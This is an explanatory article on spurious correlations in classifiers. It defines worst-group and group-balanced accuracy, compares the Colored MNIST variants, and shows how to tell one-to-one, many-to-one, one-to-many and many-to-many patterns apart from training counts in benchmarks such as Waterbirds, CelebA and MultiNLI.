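# One-to-one, many-to-one, one-to-many and many-to-many spurious correlations, and their effect on worst-group error

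## Background: labels, nuisance attributes and worst-group error

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". It learns from pictures that people have labelled, and it can come to use any pattern in them that helps predict the label, even one unrelated to what the label means. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can therefore score well in training by separating green landscapes from beige ones, but it will then fail on a cow standing on a sandy beach.

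The landscape here is a *spurious attribute*, or nuisance attribute, which is a property that goes with the label in the training data but does not define it. The link between the two is a spurious correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we should not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. The problem also occurs outside toy examples. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) mention networks for detecting pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

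### Groups, and three ways to score a classifier

In a table with labels as rows and attribute values as columns, each cell is a *group*, meaning all examples with one given label and one given attribute value. Cows and camels on grass and sand make four groups. Cows on grass and camels on sand are *aligned* groups because they follow the training correlation. The other two, cows on sand and camels on grass, are *conflicting* groups and are usually rare. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) gives a test for a single example, which is aligned if a rule that used only the attribute would classify it correctly.

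*Plain training*, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all training examples. The loss on an example grows as the classifier gives less probability to the right label. Every example has equal weight, whatever its group, so a group with 1% of the examples supplies 1% of the terms in the average.

To see what happens inside the groups, let Acc(*y*, *a*) be the share of test examples with label *y* and attribute value *a* that the classifier gets right. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of these numbers:

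$$\text{WGA} = \min_{(y,a)} \text{Acc}(y,a)$$

Worst-group error is one minus that. Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, write the same idea in terms of loss, as the largest expected loss over all groups. *Group-balanced accuracy* is the plain mean of the group accuracies. With *L* labels and *K* attribute values it is

$$\text{GBA} = \frac{1}{KL} \sum_{y} \sum_{a} \text{Acc}(y,a)$$

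Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) aim to maximise this quantity in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*. Ordinary average accuracy differs only in that it weights each group by its share of the data, P(*y*, *a*), called the *group prior*.

The three measures can give very different results. Suppose a test set of 1,000 pictures has the same mix as the training set, and three classifiers get the following invented scores.

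| Group | Pictures | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Cow on sand | 25 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| **Average accuracy** | | 95% | 97% | 91.4% |
| **Group-balanced accuracy** | | 50% | 70% | 86% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 0% | 0% | 80% |

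Classifier A uses only the landscape. Its average accuracy is 95%, but it gets every cow on sand wrong. Classifier B recognises most camels on grass, which raises balanced accuracy by 20 points, but it still misses every cow on sand, so its worst-group error is still 100%. Classifier C has the lowest average accuracy of the three but is the only one that recognises cows on sand.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, so worst-group accuracy can't exceed it. This gives an upper bound when a paper reports only balanced accuracy, but the bound gets looser as the number of groups grows. A classifier that misclassifies every example in one group can still reach a balanced accuracy of up to 75% with four groups and up to 99% with 100 groups.

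Real data show the same spread. Waterbirds is a benchmark of bird cut-outs on land or water backgrounds, where 95% of training birds have the matching background. The task in CelebA, as used here, is to predict whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 6% of the blond celebrities are male. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports all three measures for plain training. On Waterbirds, the average accuracy weighted by the training mix was 98.1%, the balanced accuracy was 88.1% and the worst-group accuracy was 70.7%. On CelebA, they were 95.3%, 81.2% and 44.9%.

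These numbers have to be measured on test images. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), plain training reached at least 99.9% accuracy on even the worst group of the *training* set. On Waterbirds, the same kind of model averaged 97.3% accuracy at test time, but its worst-group accuracy was low.

Papers also compute "average" accuracy differently. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights the group accuracies by training group size, which is the usual convention and the one in which small groups count least. Other papers average over a test set in which every combination is about equally common, so their "average" is close to group-balanced accuracy.

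### Why coloured digits

Most of the controlled work on this subject uses MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, to which experimenters add colour. The digit determines the label, and the colour is the spurious attribute. Recolouring 0.5% of the sevens is much easier than arranging for 0.5% of cows to stand on sand, so the experimenter can control every cell of the label-by-attribute table. They can also colour a test set so that all combinations are equally common. The networks are small (Nam and colleagues use three hidden layers of 100 units), so repeating a run at many strengths of correlation takes little compute. However, coloured digits are less realistic than natural photographs, which have many attributes at once, few of them as clear-cut as colour.

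Colour is an easy cue because it is visible in any patch of ink, while telling a 3 from an 8 means relating strokes in different parts of the image. Nam and colleagues tested the effect of this difference using digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time. They trained one network to predict the digit, with colour as the nuisance attribute, and another to predict the colour, with the digit as the nuisance attribute. On a balanced test set, the digit network scored 50.3%, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. The colour network scored 99.97%, compared with 100.0%. They conclude that a spurious attribute does damage only when it is easier to learn than the label. The amount of random variation in the shades made little difference. Across four levels, plain training on the digits gave between 49.7% and 51.0% balanced accuracy.

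### Three data sets that share a name

Papers use the names "Colored MNIST" and "CMNIST" for at least three different test beds, and a score on one is of little use for judging results on another.

The two-class version comes from Arjovsky and colleagues. Digits 0 to 4 get label 0 and digits 5 to 9 get label 1. They then flip a quarter of the labels at random, so that the shape of the digit predicts the final label only 75% of the time. Next they colour each image red or green to match its final label, except for 20% of images in one training set, 10% in a second and 90% in the test set, where the correlation is therefore reversed. If the two training sets are of equal size, colour matches the label in 85% of the pooled training images and shape in 75%, so when the two disagree, colour is more likely to be right. With plain training, overall (not worst-group) accuracy was 87.4% on the training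 data and 17.1% on the test data.

The label noise limits any classifier that ignores colour to 75% accuracy. A network given only greyscale images reached 73.0% at test time, close to that limit. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still uses the two-class split, with four groups, and reports worst-group and average accuracy.

The ten-digit version keeps all ten labels and has no deliberate label noise. Nam and colleagues drew ten colours at random and assigned one to each digit. Most images of a digit have that digit's colour, and the rest have one of the other nine. The ten digits and ten colours make 100 groups, of which 10 are aligned and 90 are conflicting.

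Results on this version come with a "minority ratio" of 0.5%, 1%, 2% or 5%. Liu and colleagues define it as the number of minority (conflicting) examples divided by the number of majority (aligned) ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), whose settings Liu's group adopted, define it in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* as the proportion of conflicting images in the training set. At such small values, the two definitions give nearly the same number. Lee's group also gives the counts, shown here with its balanced accuracies for plain training. The fourth column is the third divided by 90.

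| Stated ratio | Aligned images | Conflicting images | Images per conflicting group | Plain training, group-balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 54,751 | 249 | 2.8 | 35.2% |
| 1% | 54,509 | 491 | 5.5 | 52.1% |
| 2% | 54,014 | 986 | 11.0 | 65.9% |
| 5% | 52,551 | 2,449 | 27.2 | 82.2% |

The counts fit neither description exactly. For example, 249 out of 55,000 is 0.45%, about a tenth less than 0.5%, and the other rows fall short by a similar proportion. The builders may have recoloured 0.5% of the images at random, with one in ten getting its original colour again, but this is a guess. The ratio also pools all 90 conflicting groups. At 0.5%, a typical conflicting group has about three training images and a typical aligned group has about 5,500, so the ratio between two such groups is closer to one to two thousand than one to two hundred.

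Balanced accuracy on this version also has a floor. A classifier that followed colour alone would get the 10 aligned groups right and the other 90 wrong, and so score 10%. The floor would be 20% with five labels and five colours, and 50% with two of each. Nam and colleagues report that, with 99.5% of training images aligned, plain training scored 35.3% on the balanced test set and 28.2% on its conflicting images alone, which is the gap one would expect if the aligned tenth were almost all correct. Lee and colleagues used a data set of faces with two labels and two attribute values, where aligned images would have made up half of a balanced test set. They dropped the aligned images from the test because these inflated the score. Accuracy on the worst of the 90 conflicting groups may still be well below the average over conflicting images.

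The five-class version, from Zhang and colleagues, merges the digits in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on) and assigns each pair one of five colours, which gives 25 groups. In the main experiment, 99.5% of the training images have the colour assigned to their pair. The test images have random colours, so average accuracy is close to balanced accuracy. Plain training reached an average accuracy of 20.1%, about chance level, and a worst-group accuracy of 0.0%.

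Learning from Failure, the method of Nam's group, raised average accuracy to 25.0%, and Contrastive Input Morphing raised it to 36.8%, but both left worst-group accuracy at 0.0%. Classifier B showed a similar pattern in the camel example. Every other remedy in the comparison brought worst-group accuracy above 70%, so the data did not make the zero unavoidable. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) also uses a five-class version, with worst-group accuracy as its primary measure.

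Even with plain training, average accuracy can rise without a similar gain in worst-group accuracy. In the coloured-digit experiments of *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), average accuracy rose from 31.9% to 50.7% as the correlation increased from 90% to 99%, while worst-group accuracy went from 7.8% to 8.5%. The averages varied by seven or eight points between runs, so the size of their rise is uncertain, but there is no sign of a comparable rise for the worst group.

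### Four patterns

In all three versions each label has its own colour, but this need not hold in real data. Liu and colleagues named four patterns by how labels and attribute values pair up. In a *one-to-one* pattern, each label goes with one attribute value that no other label shares. In a *many-to-one* pattern, each label still goes with one value, but several labels share it, as when the 0s and the 1s are both mostly brown. In a *one-to-many* pattern, a single label goes with several values, as when some 0s are red and others dark green. A *many-to-many* pattern combines the last two, with labels that share values and labels that have several.

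The pattern depends on what the classifier has to predict as well as on how the images look. In the five-class version, 0s and 1s share both a colour and a label, so the classifier never has to tell them apart and the pattern is one-to-one. If they had different labels, the same colouring would make it many-to-one.

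## Deciding which of the four patterns a dataset has

The pattern can be found by counting the training images in each cell of the label-by-attribute table and seeing which cells have more than expected. Liu and colleagues define the patterns by which labels correlate with which attribute values, but they give no threshold for "correlate". A threshold is necessary because in most real datasets every label occurs with every attribute value at least occasionally.

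### Reading rows and columns

A reasonable threshold is the count a cell would have if the label and the attribute had nothing to do with each other. If label *y* has *R* images, attribute value *a* has *C* images and there are *N* images altogether, that expected count is

$$E(y,a) = \frac{R_y \, C_a}{N}$$

A cell is a *tie* if it holds clearly more images than the expected count, *E*(*y*, *a*). A slight excess isn't enough, because chance would put about half the cells slightly above it even if label and attribute were unrelated. This rule agrees with *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023), whose definition of a one-to-one correlation requires a positive correlation between two yes-or-no variables, "has this label" and "has this attribute value". That correlation is positive exactly when the cell holds more than *E*(*y*, *a*) images.

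The four definitions then come down to the number of ties in each row and column.

| Pattern | Ties per row (label) | Ties per column (attribute value) |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | One | One |
| Many-to-one | One | More than one in some column |
| One-to-many | More than one in some row | One |
| Many-to-many | More than one in some row | More than one in some column |

Each pattern's name puts the label first and the attribute second, so "many-to-one" means that many digits are paired with one colour. The caption to Liu's figure of the patterns describes many-to-one twice and omits one-to-one, so the definitions in the body of the paper are the ones to use.

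The counts have to come from the training images. According to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the validation and test sets in the original version of Waterbirds spread each kind of bird evenly over land and water, so a table made from those images would show no ties. If nobody has recorded the attribute, someone can label it by hand for a few hundred images of each label. That is enough to find the ties, which are large cells, but it gives only a rough idea of how small the rare cells are. Reading the columns also requires scaling each row up to its label's true count first, because a sample with equal numbers of every label makes rare labels look common.

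### Four toy tables

In the invented tables below, each digit has 1,000 images and every conflicting cell has 10.

*One-to-one*

| Digit | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **970** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | **970** | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | **970** | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | **970** |

*Many-to-one*

| Digit | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **980** | 10 | 10 |
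| 1 | **980** | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | **980** | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | **980** |

*One-to-many*

| Digit | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **485** | **485** | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | **960** | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | **960** | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | **960** |

*Many-to-many*

| Digit | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **490** | **490** | 10 | 10 |
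| 1 | **490** | **490** | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | **490** | **490** |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | **490** | **490** |

The ties are in bold. In the many-to-one table, the red column has 1,980 images, so the expected count for each digit in red is 495. Digits 0 and 1 are far above that count, and digits 2 and 3 are far below it. In the one-to-many table, the expected count for a red 0 is about 129, so 485 is a tie even though it is less than half of the row. Under a simpler rule, such as tying a digit to a colour only if more than half of its images have that colour, digit 0 would have no tie in that table, and the many-to-many table would have no ties at all.

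Liu's group built milder versions for their experiments, using all ten digits. In the many-to-one set only 0 and 1 share a colour, and in the one-to-many set only 0 has two. If each of the other digits has its own colour, the first set has nine colours and 90 groups, and the second has eleven colours and 110 groups. Most of each table is still one-to-one, so results on these sets are limited evidence about data where sharing is widespread.

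### A numerical test, and how far to trust it

With 100 labels, reading the table by eye gets tedious, and a pair of numbers can help. The *conditional entropy* of the label given the attribute is the average uncertainty about the label, in bits, that remains once the attribute is known:

$$H(Y \mid A) = -\sum_{a} P(a) \sum_{y} P(y \mid a) \log_2 P(y \mid a)$$

The uncertainty about the digit once the colour is known is 0 bits if the colour determines the digit, and 1 bit if the colour always leaves two equally likely digits. Exchanging *Y* and *A* gives the uncertainty about the colour once the digit is known. In the one-to-one table, every row and every column has shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The first share contributes 0.043 bits and the other three contribute 0.066 bits each, so the uncertainty is 0.24 bits in both directions. The same calculation gives the following values for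 the other tables.

| Toy table | Digit, given colour (bits) | Colour, given digit (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Many-to-one | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| One-to-many | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Many-to-many | 1.14 | 1.14 |

The conditional entropy of the digit given the colour rises when digits share a colour, and that of the colour given the digit rises when a digit has two colours. In the many-to-many table, both are a little over one bit because each colour has two likely digits and each digit has two likely colours.

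These values are easy to tell apart because the four toy tables have equally few conflicting images. With more conflicting images, the test can mislead. A one-to-one table with 772 images in each aligned cell and 76 in each conflicting cell has entropies of 1.14 and 1.14, the same as the many-to-many table, although each digit is still aligned with just one colour. High entropy in both directions can therefore mean either shared colours or a weak correlation, and one can tell which only by looking at the cells.

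The gap between the two numbers is also less informative than it looks. By a standard identity,

$$H(Y \mid A) - H(A \mid Y) = H(Y) - H(A)$$

where *H*(*Y*) and *H*(*A*) are the entropies of the label and the attribute taken separately. So the gap depends only on how many labels and attribute values there are and how evenly the images fill them, and not at all on which label goes with which value. In the toy tables, where the digits are equally common, an uneven set of colours does come from sharing. In real data it may have other causes.

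*Change is Hard* (2023), which compares many datasets of this kind, uses a single number instead, the normalised mutual information:

$$\frac{2\,I(A;Y)}{H(Y) + H(A)}, \qquad I(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

The mutual information *I*(*A*; *Y*) is how much uncertainty about the label the attribute removes. If the formula gives 1, the label and attribute determine each other. For the toy tables it gives 0.88, 0.77, 0.80 and 0.43, in the order above. Removing every conflicting image would raise the many-to-many value only to 0.50, because the colour could never separate 0 from 1. A low value can therefore come from the pattern as well as from a weak correlation, so it is risky to compare values between datasets with different patterns.

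No calculation on the table can show how hard the label and the attribute are to learn, which *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) raises as an objection to mutual information. Adding noise to the background of an image, for example, can make the attribute harder to learn without changing any of the counts. The digit and colour networks of Nam and colleagues are another example. The correlation was the same for both, but it harmed only the digit network.

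### Why two labels and two attribute values give one-to-one

Many popular benchmarks have just two labels and two attribute values, and this all but decides their pattern in advance. Subtract the expected count from the actual count in every cell. The differences add up to zero along each row and down each column, because the expected counts have the same totals as the real ones. So if the first cell is *d* images above expectation, its neighbour in the row must be *d* below, its neighbour in the column must be *d* below, and the remaining cell must be *d* above:

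$$\begin{pmatrix} +d & -d \\ -d & +d \end{pmatrix}$$

The ties lie on one of the two diagonals, so each row and each column has exactly one. This is a one-to-one pattern, and the larger *d* is, the stronger the correlation. If *d* is zero, there is no correlation.

If a dataset has only two labels, an attribute value that occurs more often than expected with one label occurs less often than expected with the other. The labels therefore can't share an attribute value, and the pattern is either one-to-one or one-to-many. Likewise, if there are only two attribute values, no label can be tied to both, so the pattern is either one-to-one or many-to-one. A many-to-many pattern is possible only with at least three labels and three attribute values.

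### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) lists the training counts of three widely used benchmarks. Two of them, Waterbirds and CelebA, appeared in the background section. The third, MultiNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains one of the negation words *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing*. The shares and expected counts in the table are calculated from these training counts.

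| Dataset | Label | Attribute value | Training examples | Share of the label | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird | Land | **3,486** | 95.0% | 2,711 |
| | Landbird | Water | 184 | 5.0% | 959 |
| | Waterbird | Land | 56 | 5.0% | 831 |
| | Waterbird | Water | **1,069** | 95.0% | 294 |
| CelebA | Dark hair | Male | **66,874** | 48.3% | 58,084 |
| | Dark hair | Female | 71,629 | 51.7% | 80,419 |
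| | Blond hair | Male | 1,387 | 5.7% | 10,177 |
| | Blond hair | Female | **22,880** | 94.3% | 14,090 |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | Negation | **11,158** | 16.3% | 4,885 |
| | Contradiction | No negation | 57,498 | 83.7% | 63,771 |
| | Entailment | Negation | 1,521 | 2.2% | 4,903 |
| | Entailment | No negation | **67,376** | 97.8% | 63,994 |
| | Neutral | Negation | 1,992 | 2.9% | 4,883 |
| | Neutral | No negation | **66,630** | 97.1% | 63,739 |

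Waterbirds is a clean one-to-one case. By design, 95% of landbirds appear on land and 95% of waterbirds appear on water. The backgrounds are less even because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Landbirds make up 98% of the birds on land, but waterbirds make up only 85% of the birds on water.

CelebA is one-to-one only in a weak sense. Every cell is about 8,790 images above or below its expected count, as follows from the two-by-two argument, but only the blond row is skewed. Dark-haired people are 48% male and 52% female. Dark hair is still tied to men, because women make up a larger share, 58%, of all the pictures.

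This creates a difficulty for Nam and colleagues' test from the background section, which counts an example as aligned if a rule using only the attribute would classify it correctly. Most men in CelebA have dark hair, and so do 76% of the women, so the most accurate rule using only sex would always predict "dark", and all 22,880 blond women would count as conflicting examples. Liu and colleagues, like most of the literature, count only the blond men as the minority group, which fits the expected counts better.

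MultiNLI has only two attribute values, so it can't be one-to-many. Each of its three labels is tied to one attribute value, which makes it many-to-one: contradiction is tied to negation, while entailment and neutral are both tied to "no negation". The correlation between negation and contradiction is asymmetric, since 76% of examples with a negation word are contradictions, but 84% of contradictions have no negation word. Checking only the most common attribute value for each label would miss this correlation, because that value is "no negation" for all three labels.

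Attributes that are either present or absent often have this shape. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues found an example in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many training images of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently because the pictures came from carton factories. If the watermark is rare in other classes, the carton class goes with "watermark" and the other 999 share "no watermark". This is many-to-one by the definition, although people wouldn't usually call the absence of a watermark a shared nuisance feature. In such cases it is more useful to look at the column where the attribute is present.

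Calculating the entropies from the counts confirms that they need care.

| Dataset | Label, given attribute (bits) | Attribute, given label (bits) | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| MultiNLI | 1.54 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

A two-by-two table can't be one-to-many, even though CelebA's second number is nearly twice its first, as in the one-to-many toy table. CelebA's two numbers differ because the dataset is fairly balanced by sex but not by hair colour. The normalised mutual information in the last column also doesn't rank the datasets by harm. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* reports worst-group accuracies for plain training of 60.0% on Waterbirds, 41.1% on CelebA and 65.7% on MultiNLI. CelebA has the lowest accuracy, although its normalised mutual information is a sixth of that of Waterbirds.

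### Merging and splitting change the pattern

Merging labels can change the pattern, as the five-class coloured digits showed, and so can merging attribute values. Waterbirds can be made to have any of the four patterns. It takes bird photographs labelled by species and merges gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl into "waterbird" and all other species into "landbird". It also merges four types of scene into two backgrounds. Ocean and natural lake become "water", and bamboo forest and broadleaf forest become "land". Undoing one or both of these mergers would give the following patterns, assuming that the birds in each class were placed without regard to species and that the two scenes of each kind were used about equally.

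| | Two backgrounds | Four types of scene |
|---|---|---|
| **Two labels** | One-to-one | One-to-many |
| **Species as labels** | Many-to-one | Many-to-many |

A network that uses only the background can classify 95% of the birds correctly when there are two labels, but it cannot distinguish a gull from a pelican.

Merging labels can also change a one-to-one pattern. If we merge digits 0 and 1 in the one-to-one toy table, the merged label has 980 red and 980 green images, and the pattern becomes one-to-many. The two-class version of coloured MNIST avoids this only because Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the images by the merged label.

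A bad choice of categories can even make the correlation disappear from the table. Merging the digits of the one-to-one table into 0–1 and 2–3, and recording the colour only as "red or blue" or "green or yellow", leaves exactly 1,000 images in each of the four cells, so the mutual information is zero. But the network's input still contains the actual colours, and 98% of the red images still belong to the label 0–1. It is therefore safer to start with the attribute divided as finely as a classifier could plausibly distinguish, and to merge two values only if their columns look alike.

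### Rival definitions

Papers differ in what they mean by many-to-many. Liu's group uses the term for any mixture of shared colours and multi-coloured digits. Lynch and colleagues use it more narrowly. They divide the labels into two sets and the attribute values into two sets, and require each set of labels to occur only with its own set of values. In one of their examples, bulldogs and dachshunds appear in equal proportion against desert and jungle, and two other breeds appear against two other backgrounds. Formally, the correlation between "the label is in set *j*" and "the attribute value is in set *j*" has to be exactly 1 in training and −1 at test time. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) uses the term in the same sense, referring to "disjoint groups of spurious attributes and classes".

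The many-to-many toy table above would not meet the strict wording. It has the two blocks, but the 10 images in each conflicting cell lower the correlation between them to 0.96. To reach 1 we would have to empty all eight of those cells, which would turn a problem of rare groups into one of missing combinations. The definitions also disagree about a table in which digit 0 is red or green, digit 1 is green or blue and digit 2 is blue or red. It would be many-to-many for Liu's group, since every digit has two colours and every colour has two digits, but not for Lynch's, because the shared colours link all three digits and so the digits and colours can't be divided into two sets that never mix.

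Lynch and colleagues name only the one-to-one and many-to-many patterns, and their one-to-one definition requires as many labels as attribute values, so MultiNLI fits neither category. The one-to-one definition also covers more than one-to-one patterns, because it requires a positive correlation within each matched pair of label and value but sets no condition on the other pairs. In the many-to-many toy table, each digit has a correlation of 0.32 with each of its two colours, so the table also meets the training half of the one-to-one definition. Counting ties in rows and columns avoids this overlap.

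They also claim that many-to-many correlations are not an aggregation of one-to-one correlations and can't be decomposed into them. This is right in the sense that no single pairing of labels and values can reproduce the table, but one-to-one data can still add up to many-to-many data. For example, the one-to-one toy table can be averaged with a copy in which 0 and 1 have exchanged colours, and so have 2 and 3. The average has (970 + 10) / 2 = 490 images in each cell of the blocks and 10 everywhere else, which is exactly the many-to-many table. Lynch's group built the easy and medium versions of their own many-to-many training data this way, from two training environments with opposite pairings. If the environment of each image is recorded, an analyst can make one table per environment and find a one-to-one pattern in each; otherwise the analyst has only the pooled table, which shows a many-to-many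 pattern.

Ye and colleagues use "one-to-many" in another sense, as part of their definition of a spurious correlation. In their example, an attribute value occurs in two classes of images, so a model that relies on it will get the second class wrong. Their mapping goes from one attribute value to many labels, the reverse of Liu's direction. The value only has to occur with both labels, however rarely, so the condition is met whenever conflicting examples exist. All four toy tables meet it, as do Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and it therefore can't help to tell the four patterns apart.

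The survey also describes the spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that even a perfect correlation can be spurious, and that strength should not be the test. It calls a correlation spurious if the feature is irrelevant to solving the task in the intended way. The objection seems sound, so although the counts in the table can show which labels go with which values, someone who knows the task has to decide which variable is the label and which is the nuisance. The paper also notes that we might want a model to judge the habitat instead of the bird, which would make the background the relevant feature. The table's rows and columns would then swap, and a many-to-one pattern would become one-to-many.

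### More than one attribute

The scheme assumes that each example has exactly one value of one attribute. Liu and colleagues state this assumption when they derive their method, and give the example of a bird that is on water or on land but not both. The assumption fails for some data, such as CivilComments, a collection of online comments that a classifier has to label as toxic or not. The attribute there is the demographic group that a comment mentions. A comment can mention several groups, and then it belongs in several columns. Liu and colleagues nevertheless count CivilComments among their one-to-one datasets.

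Images can also have two separate nuisance attributes. Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to study this. Each picture has a car in the centre, a background and a second object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Each of the three is either "urban" or "country", which makes eight groups, and the task is to classify the car. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car in 95% of images, independently of each other. The images of each type of car are therefore split as follows.

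| Background | Object | Share of the car type |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | 90.25% |
| Does not match | Matches | 4.75% |
| Matches | Does not match | 4.75% |
| Does not match | Does not match | 0.25% |

A table of car type against background would be one-to-one, with 95% and 5% in each row, and so would a table of car type against object. Neither table shows that the background and the object both conflict with the car type in one image in 400. The background table can also make a classifier look better than it is. On test images with the training mix, a classifier that uses only the object would score 95% in all four cells of that table, including the two where the background conflicts with the car type.

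When a dataset has two spurious cues, background and object, each combination of them can be treated as one attribute value, which gives a table with two labels and four columns. Li's group uses all eight groups but argues that worst-group accuracy is too narrow a measure, because it reflects only the images where both cues are wrong. They instead report three gaps, which are the drops from average accuracy (weighted by the training mix) to accuracy on images where the background alone, the object alone, or both fail to match the label.

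Each further yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of columns, so combining attributes soon produces a very large table. An experiment in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* suggests that training can tolerate some extra attributes. The paper trains a classifier on CelebA to minimise the loss of its worst group, but replaces recorded sex with a related attribute, whether the person was wearing lipstick. It also adds four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, which makes 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the same method with recorded sex alone and 37.8% for plain training.

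## Predicting which groups the classifier will get wrong

The ties in a table are enough to predict which groups will fail if the classifier relies on colour to the extent that colour helps it fit the training data. A *colour-only* classifier, which cannot use shape, does best by predicting the digit that has the most training images in each colour. In the one-to-one table, it labels every red image 0, every green image 1 and so on, and is right for 3,880 of the 4,000 training images, or 97%. In the many-to-one table, red covers 980 images each of 0 and 1, so the classifier must misclassify the red images of one of these digits, and its training accuracy falls to 73.5%.

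A *colour-first* classifier also uses shape, but only to choose between digits that share a colour. In the many-to-one table, it separates the red 0s from the red 1s but labels every blue image as 2. The results below follow from the counts in the toy tables.

| Toy table | Groups | Colour-only: training accuracy | Colour-only: balanced accuracy | Colour-first: training accuracy | Colour-first: balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy of both |
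|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 16 | 97% | 25% | 97% | 25% | 0% |
| Many-to-one | 12 | 73.5% | 25% | 98% | 33% | 0% |
| One-to-many | 20 | 96.25% | 25% | 96.25% | 25% | 0% |
| Many-to-many | 16 | 49% | 25% | 98% | 50% | 0% |

The colour-only classifier gives one answer per colour, so it is right in one cell of each column. With four digits, its balanced accuracy is 25% whatever the pattern. The colour-first classifier is right in every tied cell and no other, so its balanced accuracy is the fraction of cells that are tied. It reaches 50% in the many-to-many table because half of the cells there are tied. Both classifiers fail on every conflicting group in all four tables, so a difference in balanced accuracy between two patterns may come entirely from the number of tied cells.

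### Which digit the classifier predicts instead

The classifier also errs towards particular digits. For an image of a given colour, the bold cells in that colour's column show which digits the classifier may predict.

| Toy table | Failing groups | Predicted as |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Red 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| | Green 0, 2, 3 | 1 |
| | Blue 0, 1, 3 | 2 |
| | Yellow 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| Many-to-one | Red 2, 3 | 0 or 1 |
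| | Blue 0, 1, 3 | 2 |
| | Yellow 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| One-to-many | Red or green 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| | Blue 0, 2, 3 | 1 |
| | Yellow 0, 1, 3 | 2 |
| | Purple 0, 1, 2 | 3 |
| Many-to-many | Red or green 2, 3 | 0 or 1 |
| | Blue or yellow 0, 1 | 2 or 3 |

When a digit is paired with two colours, the classifier mistakes other digits in either colour for it. On a test set with 100 images in every group, the classifier in the one-to-many table predicts 0 wrongly for 600 images and 1 wrongly for only 300. It also recognises digit 0 in two of the five colours (40%) and each other digit in only one (20%). Digit 0 therefore has the highest accuracy averaged over colours, even though it is also the most common false prediction.

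Painting all the test digits the same colour can show which digits a trained network mistakes others for. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) did this with networks trained on ten digits, each with its own colour, and tabulated true against predicted digits for each test colour. If a network follows colour alone, all the predictions in such a table fall on a single digit.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* provides evidence, using the five-class version, that the conflicting cells are the ones that fail. Its method trains a first network, then sends the images of each class to an "easy" branch if that network classified them correctly and to a "hard" branch if it did not. The easy branches received 98.7% of the images whose colour matched their class, and the hard branches received 83.7% of those with any other colour. The four wrong colours contributed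 about equally to the hard branches.

The reverse inference, from a training error to a rare group, is less safe. Suppose a fraction *ρ* of the examples is aligned, and a network follows the attribute in all but a fraction *ε* of cases. With two labels, the paper derives the share of conflicting examples among the network's errors:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

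With *ρ* at 95% and *ε* at 2%, the share is 72%. It drops to 20% if *ρ* is 99.5%, as in the five-class digits, because 2% of the aligned images then outnumber all the conflicting ones.

### Does a shared colour help the rare groups?

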